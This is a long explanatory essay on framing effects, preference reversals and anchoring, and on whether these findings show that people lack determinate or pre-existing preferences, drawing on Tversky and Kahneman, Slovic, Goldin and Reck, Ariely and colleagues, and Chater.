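# Framing effects and whether people have determinate beliefs and preferences

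## What is a framing effect, and what is in dispute?

A framing effect is a change in people's judgments or choices that follows a change in how the same options are described. In the best-known case, the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked university students to imagine that the United States faces an outbreak that will probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and a second group in terms of deaths.

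| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
| Deaths | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance of no deaths and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths |

The two rows describe the same options. If 200 of the 600 live, then 600 − 200 = 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are the same gamble, because saving all 600 means nobody dies, saving nobody means all 600 die, and the probabilities are the same. On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 lives, as many as the sure programme, so the two differ only in risk. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the sure programme, and 78 percent of the second group chose the gamble.

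The two descriptions match only if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 are saved and the other 400 die, which the text does not state. Most researchers have assumed this reading, but some critics have not.

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same option, outcome or fact. Experiments on risky-choice framing, like the disease problem, offer a sure option and a gamble, and describe both as gains or both as losses. Experiments on attribute framing describe one property of one object in either positive or negative terms. In an example reprinted in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), some participants read that 85% of patients who receive a new treatment survive at least five years, and others read that 15% die within five years. Both groups have learned the same statistic, but people typically rate the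 treatment higher when they read about survival. Participants rate a single treatment rather than choose between options, and a rating of how well a treatment works looks at least as much like a belief as like a preference.

Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* lists a third type, goal framing, in which a message urges people to do something, such as wear a seatbelt, by stating either the advantages of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it. Goal framing has played a smaller part in the argument about whether people have preferences at all.

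Framing effects can also occur without cheerful or gloomy words, when two descriptions differ only in how they lay out the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. Before the game starts, the player must choose what to receive at the second stage, either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of $30 for the first option and a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% chance of $45 for the second. Most people who read the two-stage version chose the $30 option, and most people who read the multiplied-out version chose the $45 option, even though one participant in ten was going to play for real money.

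### Same facts or different facts

Political scientists and media researchers also use "framing" more loosely. A speaker can present a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a free speech issue or as a public safety issue, and people's opinions of the rally can depend on which one the speaker chooses. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this an emphasis framing effect. He contrasts it with equivalence framing effects, which are the effects of logically equivalent wordings, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment.

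The difference matters because the two messages about the rally state different facts. Someone who had not thought about the risk of violence has a new reason to oppose the rally once she hears about it. If she changes her mind, that is no evidence that she lacked a preference before or lacks one now. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman 2025), a systematic review, reports that about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. Research on emphasis framing is therefore mostly irrelevant to whether people have determinate beliefs and preferences.

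Sorting real examples into the two kinds takes some care. In American surveys from 1984 to 1986, 20 to 25 percent of respondents said that the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65 percent said this of "assistance to the poor". The political scientist Larry Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, treats the two phrases as names for one set of programmes. Druckman, discussing a similar pair of questions, argues that "poor people" covers many who are not on welfare, in which case the respondents were answering different questions. Druckman seems right, so the example is weaker than the large difference in percentages suggests. Equivalence is much easier to check when the descriptions being compared use percentages or probabilities.

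Researchers judge the results of these experiments against two principles. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the same options receive the same judgments and choices. Procedure invariance requires that different ways of asking for a preference yield the same ranking. A person who picks one bet over another, and then demands a higher price for the bet she turned down, violates procedure invariance even if the descriptions of the bets haven't changed. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, regard invariance as essential to any theory of rational choice, a claim with both defenders and critics.

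### Held, determinate and rational

Both principles concern how a person's answers ought to fit together. A further question is whether the person has a belief or preference for those answers to express. That question has two parts, which are easy to confuse.

Part of the dispute is whether people have beliefs and preferences before elicitation, which is the act of getting someone to state or show them through a question, a choice or a price. An attitude (a belief or preference) is held if it exists before elicitation and helps to explain the answer. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes three possibilities, taken from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. Values might exist in people as body temperature does, so that people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. People might know their values directly, as they know the multiplication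 table. Or they might commonly construct their values while answering. In the first two cases, the attitudes are held. Slovic thinks the evidence often favours the third, and he extends the point from preferences to beliefs.

The other part is whether people's preferences and beliefs are determinate. A preference is determinate if there is a fact about which option the person prefers, and a belief is determinate if there is a fact about what the person believes.

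A person can hold an attitude without having settled every question about it. McKenzie and colleagues mention a hat that someone values at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure. Suppose the owner has valued it that way for years. She would refuse $5 for it and accept $30, but at $15 there may be no fact about whether she prefers the hat or the money. Her attitude still existed long before anyone made an offer, and it helps explain why she turns down the $5.

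An attitude can also be determinate even if the person did not hold it beforehand. A diner reads about a dish she has never heard of and works out from the ingredients that she would like it better than the soup. She would have reached the same verdict however the waiter had described the dish. She had no preference about it when she sat down, but she has a determinate one by the time she orders.

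Neither property makes an attitude rational. A gambler who has believed for years that red is "due" after a run of black has a determinate but irrational belief. Someone who firmly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has three determinate but inconsistent preferences, and a trader could charge her a little for each swap until she had her original drink back and less money. Rationality also does not require people to hold attitudes in advance. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers often conflate constructed preferences with incoherent ones. They argue that no norm requires a person to have a ready-made value for every possible object, and that people could in principle construct their preferences consistently. In their 2025 paper, they go further and argue that rational preferences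 may leave some options unranked.

Much of the dispute over framing comes from conflating these properties, because researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar experiments. Tversky and Kahneman drew a conclusion about rationality in 1986, that no single theory can both prescribe how people should choose and accurately describe how they do. Slovic's conclusion was about whether people hold preferences. Bartels drew the most radical conclusion, that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences".

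### The argument

Bartels also comes closest to spelling out the inference from framing effects to missing preferences. In 1997 a ballot in Houston, Texas, asked voters whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and 55 percent voted no. Polls had suggested that the same voters would say yes to a ban on discrimination and "preferential treatment", which would have had the same legal effect. Bartels reasons that if citizens had "definite, preexisting preferences" on the issue, any reasonable wording might bring them out equally well.

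That phrase combines the two properties just distinguished. "Definite" means roughly "determinate", and "preexisting" means "held". The argument is easier to assess if it concerns only determinacy.

1. A person who determinately prefers one option to another would choose it under any equivalent description.
2. People's choices change with the description.
3. So in those cases they had no determinate preference.

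Suppose someone picks the sure programme when she reads about lives saved but would pick the gamble if she read about deaths. By step 1, if she determinately preferred either option, she would pick it under both wordings. Her choice depends on the wording, so she determinately prefers neither.

The remaining possibilities are that she ranks the programmes as exactly equal or that she does not rank them at all. The smallest improvement to one option would break an exact tie, and McKenzie and colleagues (2025) think such ties are rare among complex options. They allow an exception for problems whose options have equal average outcomes. In the disease problem, a person who cares only about the average number of lives saved is exactly indifferent, and can pick either programme under either wording without fault.

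The argument depends mainly on Step 1, which is easy to mistake for description invariance. Step 1 is a claim about how anyone with a determinate preference will in fact choose, whereas description invariance is a norm about how people ought to choose. Someone can accept the norm without accepting Step 1, because people with perfectly clear preferences sometimes make mistakes when they choose.

A comparison that Tversky and Kahneman made in 1981 can support that doubt. They likened frames to vantage points from which someone views two neighbouring mountains. Which mountain looks taller may depend on the vantage point, but there is a fact about their heights. If preferences resemble the mountains, then choices that change with the frame show that people misjudge their options, but there may still be a fact about which option they prefer. Tversky and Kahneman later observed that people obey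 invariance when they can easily see that it applies, which fits this picture fairly well.

But the comparison assumes that people have a definite preference however the options are described, which is what the argument denies. A surveyor can measure a mountain without relying on how it looks from the road, but it is much less clear how anyone could measure a person's preference without describing the options to them, and then we have to decide which description to trust. Bartels raises this problem about surveys in which far more Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech than would "forbid" it, and sees no sensible way to decide which answer is the true opinion.

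Someone who wants to resist the conclusion, or to limit it, has four replies available:

- Few individuals change: many people would give the same answer under both wordings, and the argument does not touch them.
- The frames are not truly equivalent: people who answer differently are responding to different information, so step 2 does not describe a change of wording alone.
- Step 1 asks too much: a person can determinately prefer an option and still fail to choose it under some descriptions.
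- The conclusion is right but local: people lack a determinate preference between some pairs of options, and have determinate preferences about a great many others.

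## How many people change their answer when the description changes?

If only a few people would change their answer with the wording, framing effects don't threaten the idea that everyone else has determinate preferences. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment cannot show how many would, because nobody in it answered both versions of the disease problem. Of the 152 people who got the lives-saved version, 72 percent chose the sure programme, compared with 22 percent of the 155 others who got the deaths version. The gap is 50 percentage points, though with groups of this size, chance could have moved it by about 10 points in either direction.

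### How large is the effect?

Researchers usually compare such gaps across experiments with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Standard formulas convert percentages to the same scale, and the 1981 result is above 1.

Later estimates are lower. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 100 framing studies, with about 30,000 participants, and found an average d of 0.31. Many of those studies used designs quite unlike the disease problem. A second meta-analysis, by Steiger and Kühberger (2018), found 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones. For problems modelled closely on the original, Kühberger and colleagues found in 1999 that 63 percent chose the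 sure option when it was described as a gain and 41 percent when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points.

The most trustworthy figure probably comes from the Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014), which ran the same set of classic experiments on 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. The project reported every result, so publication bias could not inflate the average. For the disease problem, it found a d of 0.60. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of about the same size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. A d of 0.60 corresponds to something like 64 percent choosing the sure programme under one wording and 36 percent under the other, so the effect is real but only about half as large as in 1981.

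Estimates for the wider literature are less certain. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 109 articles on moral problems framed in positive or negative terms. They found an average d of 0.50 among experiments that showed each participant one frame. Small studies with small effects were missing from their data, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average to 0.22, but the correction relies on guessing which studies are missing, so this figure is also uncertain. The Many Labs result suggests that it is too low for the disease problem.

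There is less evidence of this kind about attribute framing. Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) pooled 25 studies of how people respond to positive and negative descriptions of food. The wording had a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on their intentions (d = 0.05). Wording can apparently change how someone rates a product without much changing what she plans to do about it.

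### What makes the effect smaller?

Many changes to the disease problem have little effect on the framing gap. DeKay and colleagues (2022) replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, and varied the amounts at stake, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost all of these variations. McDonald and colleagues found no reliable difference between students and other people, or between online and in-person experiments.

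Changes to the description of the options matter more. In another experiment from 2001, Druckman stated both halves of the sure outcome, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die, and the effect disappeared, though this result has more than one explanation. In *An information processing view of framing effects* (1996), Jou, Shanteau and Harris also eliminated the effect by using longer scenarios that changed how participants understood the problem. McKenzie and colleagues note that the usual pattern changes when the important outcomes have low probabilities, or when the problem gives percentages of lives instead of numbers.

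Careful thought does not reliably reduce the effect. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave seven problems to 365 Princeton students. They asked half of the students to justify their choices, and measured everyone's "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Students who justified their choices were no less susceptible, and neither were those with high scores. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68 percent when they read about deaths. Some earlier researchers had found that justification reduces the effect, but the reductions were inconsistent. Sieck and Yates (1997) had participants contemplate a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap remained in the disease problem.

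### From groups to individuals

All the percentages so far come from between-subjects designs, in which different people see each frame. McDonald and colleagues counted 86 articles with such designs and only 19 with within-subjects designs, in which each person sees both frames. A between-subjects experiment with random assignment can show that the wording changes a group's answers on average, but not how many people in the group would change their answer.

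Group totals can understate how many people change their answer, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Some people might choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, as Tversky and Kahneman expected. Others might do the reverse, perhaps because talk of deaths makes them cautious.

The 1981 figures still limit the share of people who would answer the two versions differently. Suppose that a share *x* would move against the usual direction, choosing the gamble in the lives-saved version and the sure programme in the deaths version. The gap between the groups, 0.50, is the share who move with the wording minus the share who move against it. The share who move with it must therefore be 0.50 + *x*, and the total who would answer differently is 0.50 + 2*x*. The value of *x* can be no lower than zero and no higher than 0.22,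 because only 22 percent of people chose the sure programme in the deaths version. Between 50 and 94 percent of people would therefore answer the two versions differently.

| How a person would answer | If nobody moves against the wording | If as many as possible do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure programme in both versions | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble in both versions | 28% | 6% |
| Sure programme for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
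| Gamble for lives saved, sure programme for deaths | 0% | 22% |
| Total who answer differently | 50% | 94% |

The calculation ignores sampling error and assumes that the two groups were alike apart from the wording they saw. It also counts people who would change their answer for any reason, including those who choose more or less at random.

A smaller effect does not narrow this range. Given the 63 and 41 percent from the 1999 meta-analysis, the share who would answer differently could be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. If exactly half of each group chose the sure programme, the experiment would show no framing effect, yet every person might have answered the other version differently. A 20-point gap is therefore not evidence that 80 percent of people are unaffected. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis of moral judgments, by Demaree-Cotton (2016), for making this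 inference.

A change in description can also change many people's answers without changing the majority's choice. Takemura (1993) found that among participants who had to justify their choice, 54 percent took the risky option when the outcomes were described as gains, and 81 percent when they were described as losses. He did not count this as a framing effect, since most people chose the risky option in both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree, and for the question of determinate preferences they are clearly right, because at least 27 percent of those people would have given different answers to the two versions.

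### Asking the same person twice

LeBoeuf and Shafir showed both versions to each of another 292 Princeton students, with about 50 minutes of unrelated tasks in between and new names for the programmes the second time. Half of the students read about lives saved first, and half read about deaths first. Seventy-two percent chose the same programme both times. Of the 28 percent who switched, three-quarters (about 21 percent of all the students) did so in the usual direction, and the rest (about 7 percent) switched the opposite way. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that Frisch (1993) and Stanovich and West (1998) found similar proportions.

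A switching rate of 28 percent is far below the minimum of 50 percent that follows from the 1981 figures, partly because the wording had a smaller effect on these students. Their first answers amount to an ordinary between-subjects experiment, in which 25 percent chose the gamble after reading about lives saved and 57 percent after reading about deaths. That 32-point gap implies that at least 32 percent would have answered differently if they had read the other version first. The observed 28 percent is only slightly lower, and the difference could be chance.

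The discrepancy in net movement is larger. If answering one version had no influence on how students answered the other, the share who moved with the wording should have exceeded the share who moved against it by about 32 percentage points. In fact, 21 percent moved with the wording and 7 percent moved against it, a difference of only 14 points. The most likely explanation is that many students remembered their first answer, or at least recognised the problem, and stuck to what they had said.

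Aczel, Szollosi and Bago explain in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers usually assume participants who discover the purpose of the test will override their spontaneous response to be coherent. Experimenters add delays and filler questions to prevent this.

LeBoeuf and Shafir's data on need for cognition also suggest that memory contributes to consistency. Students with high scores were more consistent than students with low scores (79 percent versus 65 percent), but the wording had affected both groups' first answers to the same degree. The high scorers were better at matching their earlier choice, and LeBoeuf and Shafir call their consistency "an artifact of sorts". When Levin and colleagues (2002) left a week between the two versions of several problems, need for cognition no longer predicted who was consistent. Stanovich and West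 found that people of higher cognitive ability are more consistent, but this finding needs the same caution because they did not report whether the first frame affected those people less.

A rough reconstruction suggests that some of the 72 percent who chose the same programme twice were keeping to a choice that the first frame had helped to produce, and had not necessarily preferred that programme all along. It assumes that each kind of switch was equally common whichever version came first. Among the students who began with lives saved, 25 percent chose the gamble and 7 percentage points later switched to the sure programme, leaving 18 percent who chose the gamble twice. Among those who began with deaths, 57 percent chose the gamble and 21 points later switched, leaving 36 percent. The two groups would have been equally consistent, but the share who chose the gamble both times would have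 been twice as large in the second group.

Within-subjects designs may also do the opposite and count too many people as responding to the frame. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would switch half the time, whatever the wording. The 7 percent who moved against the wording are a hint that some switching was noise. The hint is stronger in LeBoeuf and Shafir's other problem, a vote between two candidates, where 38 percent switched and 43 percent of those did so in the unexpected direction. That problem was not a pure change of description, though, because it also changed which candidate stood for the status quo. The experiment had no control group that read the same version twice, which would have shown how often people change their answers anyway.

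These results suggest that the share of people whose answer depends on the wording is higher than within-subjects studies have measured, though nobody knows by how much. Even the measured rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that few people change their answer, since only 43 percent of the students were consistent on both problems they saw.

### Recovering preferences from framed choices

These numbers matter to economists, who normally infer people's preferences from their choices and use those preferences to judge which policies would make people better off. If a person's choices vary with the frame, economists will infer contradictory preferences for that person.

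*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a cautious rule under which a person counts as preferring one option to another only if they would never choose the other when both were available, whatever the frame. Someone who would choose the sure programme in both versions of the disease problem therefore counts as preferring it. For someone who would switch, the rule gives no ranking. Economists may set aside a frame if there is independent reason to think that people choose badly in it, for instance when a shop leaves sales tax off the price tag. There is no obvious reason to set aside either version of the disease problem.

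The rule is hard to apply when each person has answered only once, since no one can then tell who would have switched. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck devised a way round this, which they published in final form in 2020. In the working paper, Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, set out four assumptions:

- A person's preference does not depend on the frame. The season is not a frame for a choice between hot chocolate and ice cream, because people may really want different things in winter and summer.
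- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how she would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in every frame prefers that option.
- If the frame affects people's choices, it pushes all of them in the same direction.

Given these assumptions, anyone who chooses against the push of the frame must be a consistent chooser. In the disease problem, reading about deaths pushes people towards the gamble. The 22 percent who chose the sure programme anyway would also have chosen it after reading about lives saved. Likewise, the 28 percent who chose the gamble after reading about lives saved would also have chosen it after reading about deaths. Random assignment makes each group representative of the whole, so we can add the two percentages and conclude that 50 percent of people are consistent choosers.

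The share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme is then 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44. The other 56 percent prefer the gamble, which is between the 28 percent who chose it when they read about lives saved and the 78 percent who chose it when they read about deaths. In general, if a share *p* chooses an option in the frame that favours it and a share *q* chooses it in the other frame, the share of consistent choosers who prefer it is *q* / (*q* + 1 − *p*).

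It is doubtful that the frame pushes everyone the same way, because a quarter of the switchers in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment switched in the opposite direction. If 10 percent of people in the 1981 experiment would move against the wording, they would be included in both the 22 percent and the 28 percent, and the method would wrongly count them as consistent. Removing them leaves 12 and 18 percent, so only 30 percent of people would be consistent, and 40 percent of those would prefer the sure programme. Goldin and Reck show that such errors always move the estimate towards one half, so the true share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme would be at most 44 percent.

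The assumption about consistent choosers can fail too. People may make the same mistake in every frame the experimenter uses, and another description might have changed their answer.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the calculation does not determine the preferences of the other half. The share of the whole population that prefers the sure programme could range from 22 percent, if all of that half really prefer the gamble, to 72 percent, if they all really prefer the sure programme. If some people may switch in the opposite direction to the one the wording encourages, the range widens to between 0 and 94 percent.

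Goldin and Reck suggest ways to narrow the range. One is to assume that people who switch have the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same age, education and so on. Another is to make some people more susceptible to the frame, for instance by asking them to memorise a ten-digit number while they choose, and see which preferences disappear from the consistent group. Such checks are useful because consistent choosers may not be typical. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that the employees most sensitive to whether enrolment was the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

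These methods assume that everyone, including people who switch, strictly prefers one of the two options. For pensions this is plausible, since an employee who never opens the enrolment form may well have a preference she has not acted on. Participants in the disease problem, by contrast, have read about both programmes and picked one. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that, for anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers lack preferences that matter, the analysis stops at the consistent half. The other half could make the same choices whether they had firm preferences and one wording misled them, were exactly indifferent, or had no preference between the programmes at all.

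## Do framing effects show that preferences are made up when people are asked?

Slovic thinks that people construct their preferences mainly when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. They have no "master list" of values to consult, so they use whatever strategy the task suggests, such as comparing the options on the most important feature, ignoring features the options share, or starting from a number and adjusting it. Different strategies can lead to different choices, which would explain why answers vary with the wording.

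Framing effects are only part of the evidence. Slovic relies mainly on preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Every participant both chooses and sets prices, so the contradictions appear within individuals' answers and not just between groups.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

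- The safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safer bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 students asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

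No money was at stake in that experiment, but 14 other students played for money, with a roulette wheel. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one who had chosen the safer of two bets three times in a row. It gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100, while the riskier bet gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, then 650, then 550.

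A trader could exploit these answers with what is called a money pump. She sells the student the riskier bet for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and she can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

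Could the students have had consistent preferences and simply made slips? In the first experiment, their answers divided as follows:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If people truly prefer the safer bet in a share *p* of cases, and misreport their preference with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing, the top right cell should equal *p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*). The other cells have similar formulas. If the cells are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, solving the equations gives *p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*), which is about 0.29 here. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so no values fit. The nearest possible value of *p* is one half, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally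 common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other. The model assumes that slips are equally likely whichever bet someone prefers, so its failure rules out only this simple kind of noise.

Reversals have also persisted despite attempts to remove them. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They used real incentives and controlled for thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, but the reversals remained.

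The most likely explanation is that naming a price draws people's attention to the money in the bet, because a price is itself an amount of money. People seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. The safer bet needs little adjustment, from $4 to about $3.95, while the riskier one needs a lot, from $16 to about $3.94. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money, and Slovic reports that they fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals should also occur when no risk is involved. In one experiment, 74 percent of participants chose $1,600 in 18 months over $2,500 in five years, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later payment.

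### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

People can also look as though they have stable preferences when they don't. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be truthful. Their average prices nevertheless rose with their social security numbers:

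| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the individual figures are rough. But more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", meaning that an arbitrary number influences the first price and later prices are consistent with the first.

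They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the average wine, she will have to offer more than $25 for the rare one.

The students may have known little about the products, so Ariely and colleagues ran another experiment with something participants could sample in full, a piercing 30-second tone. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked another group the same question about 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. The gap had not narrowed after nine rounds, but both groups asked for more money for longer tones, in about the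 same proportions.

In a version with longer tones, some people priced tones of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and others priced them in the reverse order. The first group asked $7.15 for the 600-second tone, while the second group, who priced it first, asked $5.16. People who start with the shortest tone and add something for each longer one can reach a very different price from people who start with the longest, although each person's prices look sensible.

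Orderly prices are therefore weak evidence that people held those values beforehand. (They may still be worth having: Shlomi Sher argues in the James S. McDonnell Foundation's *The rational construction of preference* that local consistency is valuable even when the individual decisions are arbitrary.)

Later experiments have cast doubt on the claim in coherent arbitrariness that people's initial valuations are arbitrary. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 participants roll a ten-sided die twice to generate a price for a bottle of wine, so everyone could see that the number meant nothing. Participants with high numbers asked €6.07 for the bottle and those with low numbers asked €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. Ioannidis and colleagues also pooled 19 earlier studies with real incentives and found an effect only where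 participants could have taken the number to be informative. This group includes studies that used social security numbers, which about a third of the participants in one older experiment thought were informative.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, covers judgments of many kinds. It found a large average effect, but the effect was reduced or absent for random numbers and when participants had incentives. The research blog Data Colada, however, defends the 2003 results, noting that a replication with annoying sounds found an effect of similar relative size and that one of the blog's writers repeats the social security experiment in class every year.

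If people treat 50 cents as a hint about the going rate, their prices are not simply arbitrary. But Ariely and colleagues have some evidence that such hints don't fully explain the prices people give. They played 44 people three different unpleasant sounds and asked about payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for some and falling order for others. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers and so had the same information from them. The group that started with 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, while the group that started with 10 cents asked for 45. The first price seems to have had an effect beyond the information it gave. It is reasonable to conclude that people often lack exact prices for unfamiliar things, but it is much less certain that a number they know to be random will change what they would pay for a bottle of wine.

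### What "constructed" can mean

Researchers who say that people construct their preferences may have any of four accounts in mind.

| Account | What the person had before the question | Why her answers conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing was there | No attitude on the matter | The question or wording supplies an answer |
| Something imprecise | A range of values or a rough ranking | Several answers are acceptable, and the context picks one |
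| A stable value, retrieved with noise | An exact value | She makes random errors in reporting it |
| A new answer from stable goals | General goals, but no answer to this question | Different questions lead her to reason differently |

If people retrieve a stable value with some random error, they have had determinate preferences all along, and "construction" is a misleading name for what they do. Random error alone cannot explain framing effects, because it would be equally common under both wordings, and the groups given each wording would give the same answers on average. It also doesn't easily explain preference reversals that go mostly in one direction.

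Noise plays some part, though. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 101 people choose repeatedly between a 30% chance of £40 and a 70% chance of £15, and between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £12. Answers varied a good deal. For example, participants took the riskier bet over a sure £7 half the time. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sure amount that each person found as attractive as each bet. Only 10 of the 101 people ranked the bets one way by these amounts and the other way when choosing between them directly. But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state how much each bet was worth to them, the usual reversals were common again.

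People's choices among bets are fairly consistent, despite some noise, and pricing sets off a different kind of reasoning. That doesn't prove that the choices reveal what people really prefer. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of preference reversals in a 1990 experiment to "overpricing" of the riskier bet, by which they meant only that people asked for more than an amount of cash they would choose over the bet. Slovic points out that the label does not imply that choosing is accurate and pricing is biased.

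Some of the evidence fits badly with the idea that people had no preferences before they were asked. The students with high and low social security numbers agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball. In another experiment with unpleasant sounds, the starting number changed people's prices but not how they ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They apparently had a view about how bad the sound was but didn't know how to convert that into dollars. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies suggesting that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

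Two possibilities remain, that people have imprecise attitudes or that they form new answers from stable goals, and we can't use conflicting answers to decide between them. The student who was offered the roulette bets wanted more points and a better chance of winning them. If his goals determined exactly how much of one to give up for the other, he had a determinate preference and at least one of his answers was a mistake. If his goals left this open, he had no determinate preference between the bets, and neither answer was wrong on its own. He would have given the same answers in either case. The same is true of people who would switch their answers in the disease problem.

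Framing effects and preference reversals are therefore good evidence that people often work out their answers on the spot, but they are not enough to show that there was no fact about what those people preferred.

### The flat mind

The psychologist Nick Chater defends a much more radical view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the mind improvises each thought as it is needed, guided by memories of earlier thoughts, and that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences for a question to reveal. His opening example is Anna Karenina. She is fictional, so there is no fact about what she secretly wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater thinks the inner depths of real people are just as much an invention.

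Much of Chater's evidence comes from outside the study of preferences. The eye picks up fine detail only near the point it is looking at, yet people feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail. Whenever they check any part of it, the detail appears, so they assume it was in their minds all along. Chater thinks people make the same mistake about their beliefs and desires, because an answer comes so quickly whenever they ask themselves a question. He also discusses patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The hemisphere that controls speech will fluently explain an action that the other hemisphere started, although it has no access to the real reason.

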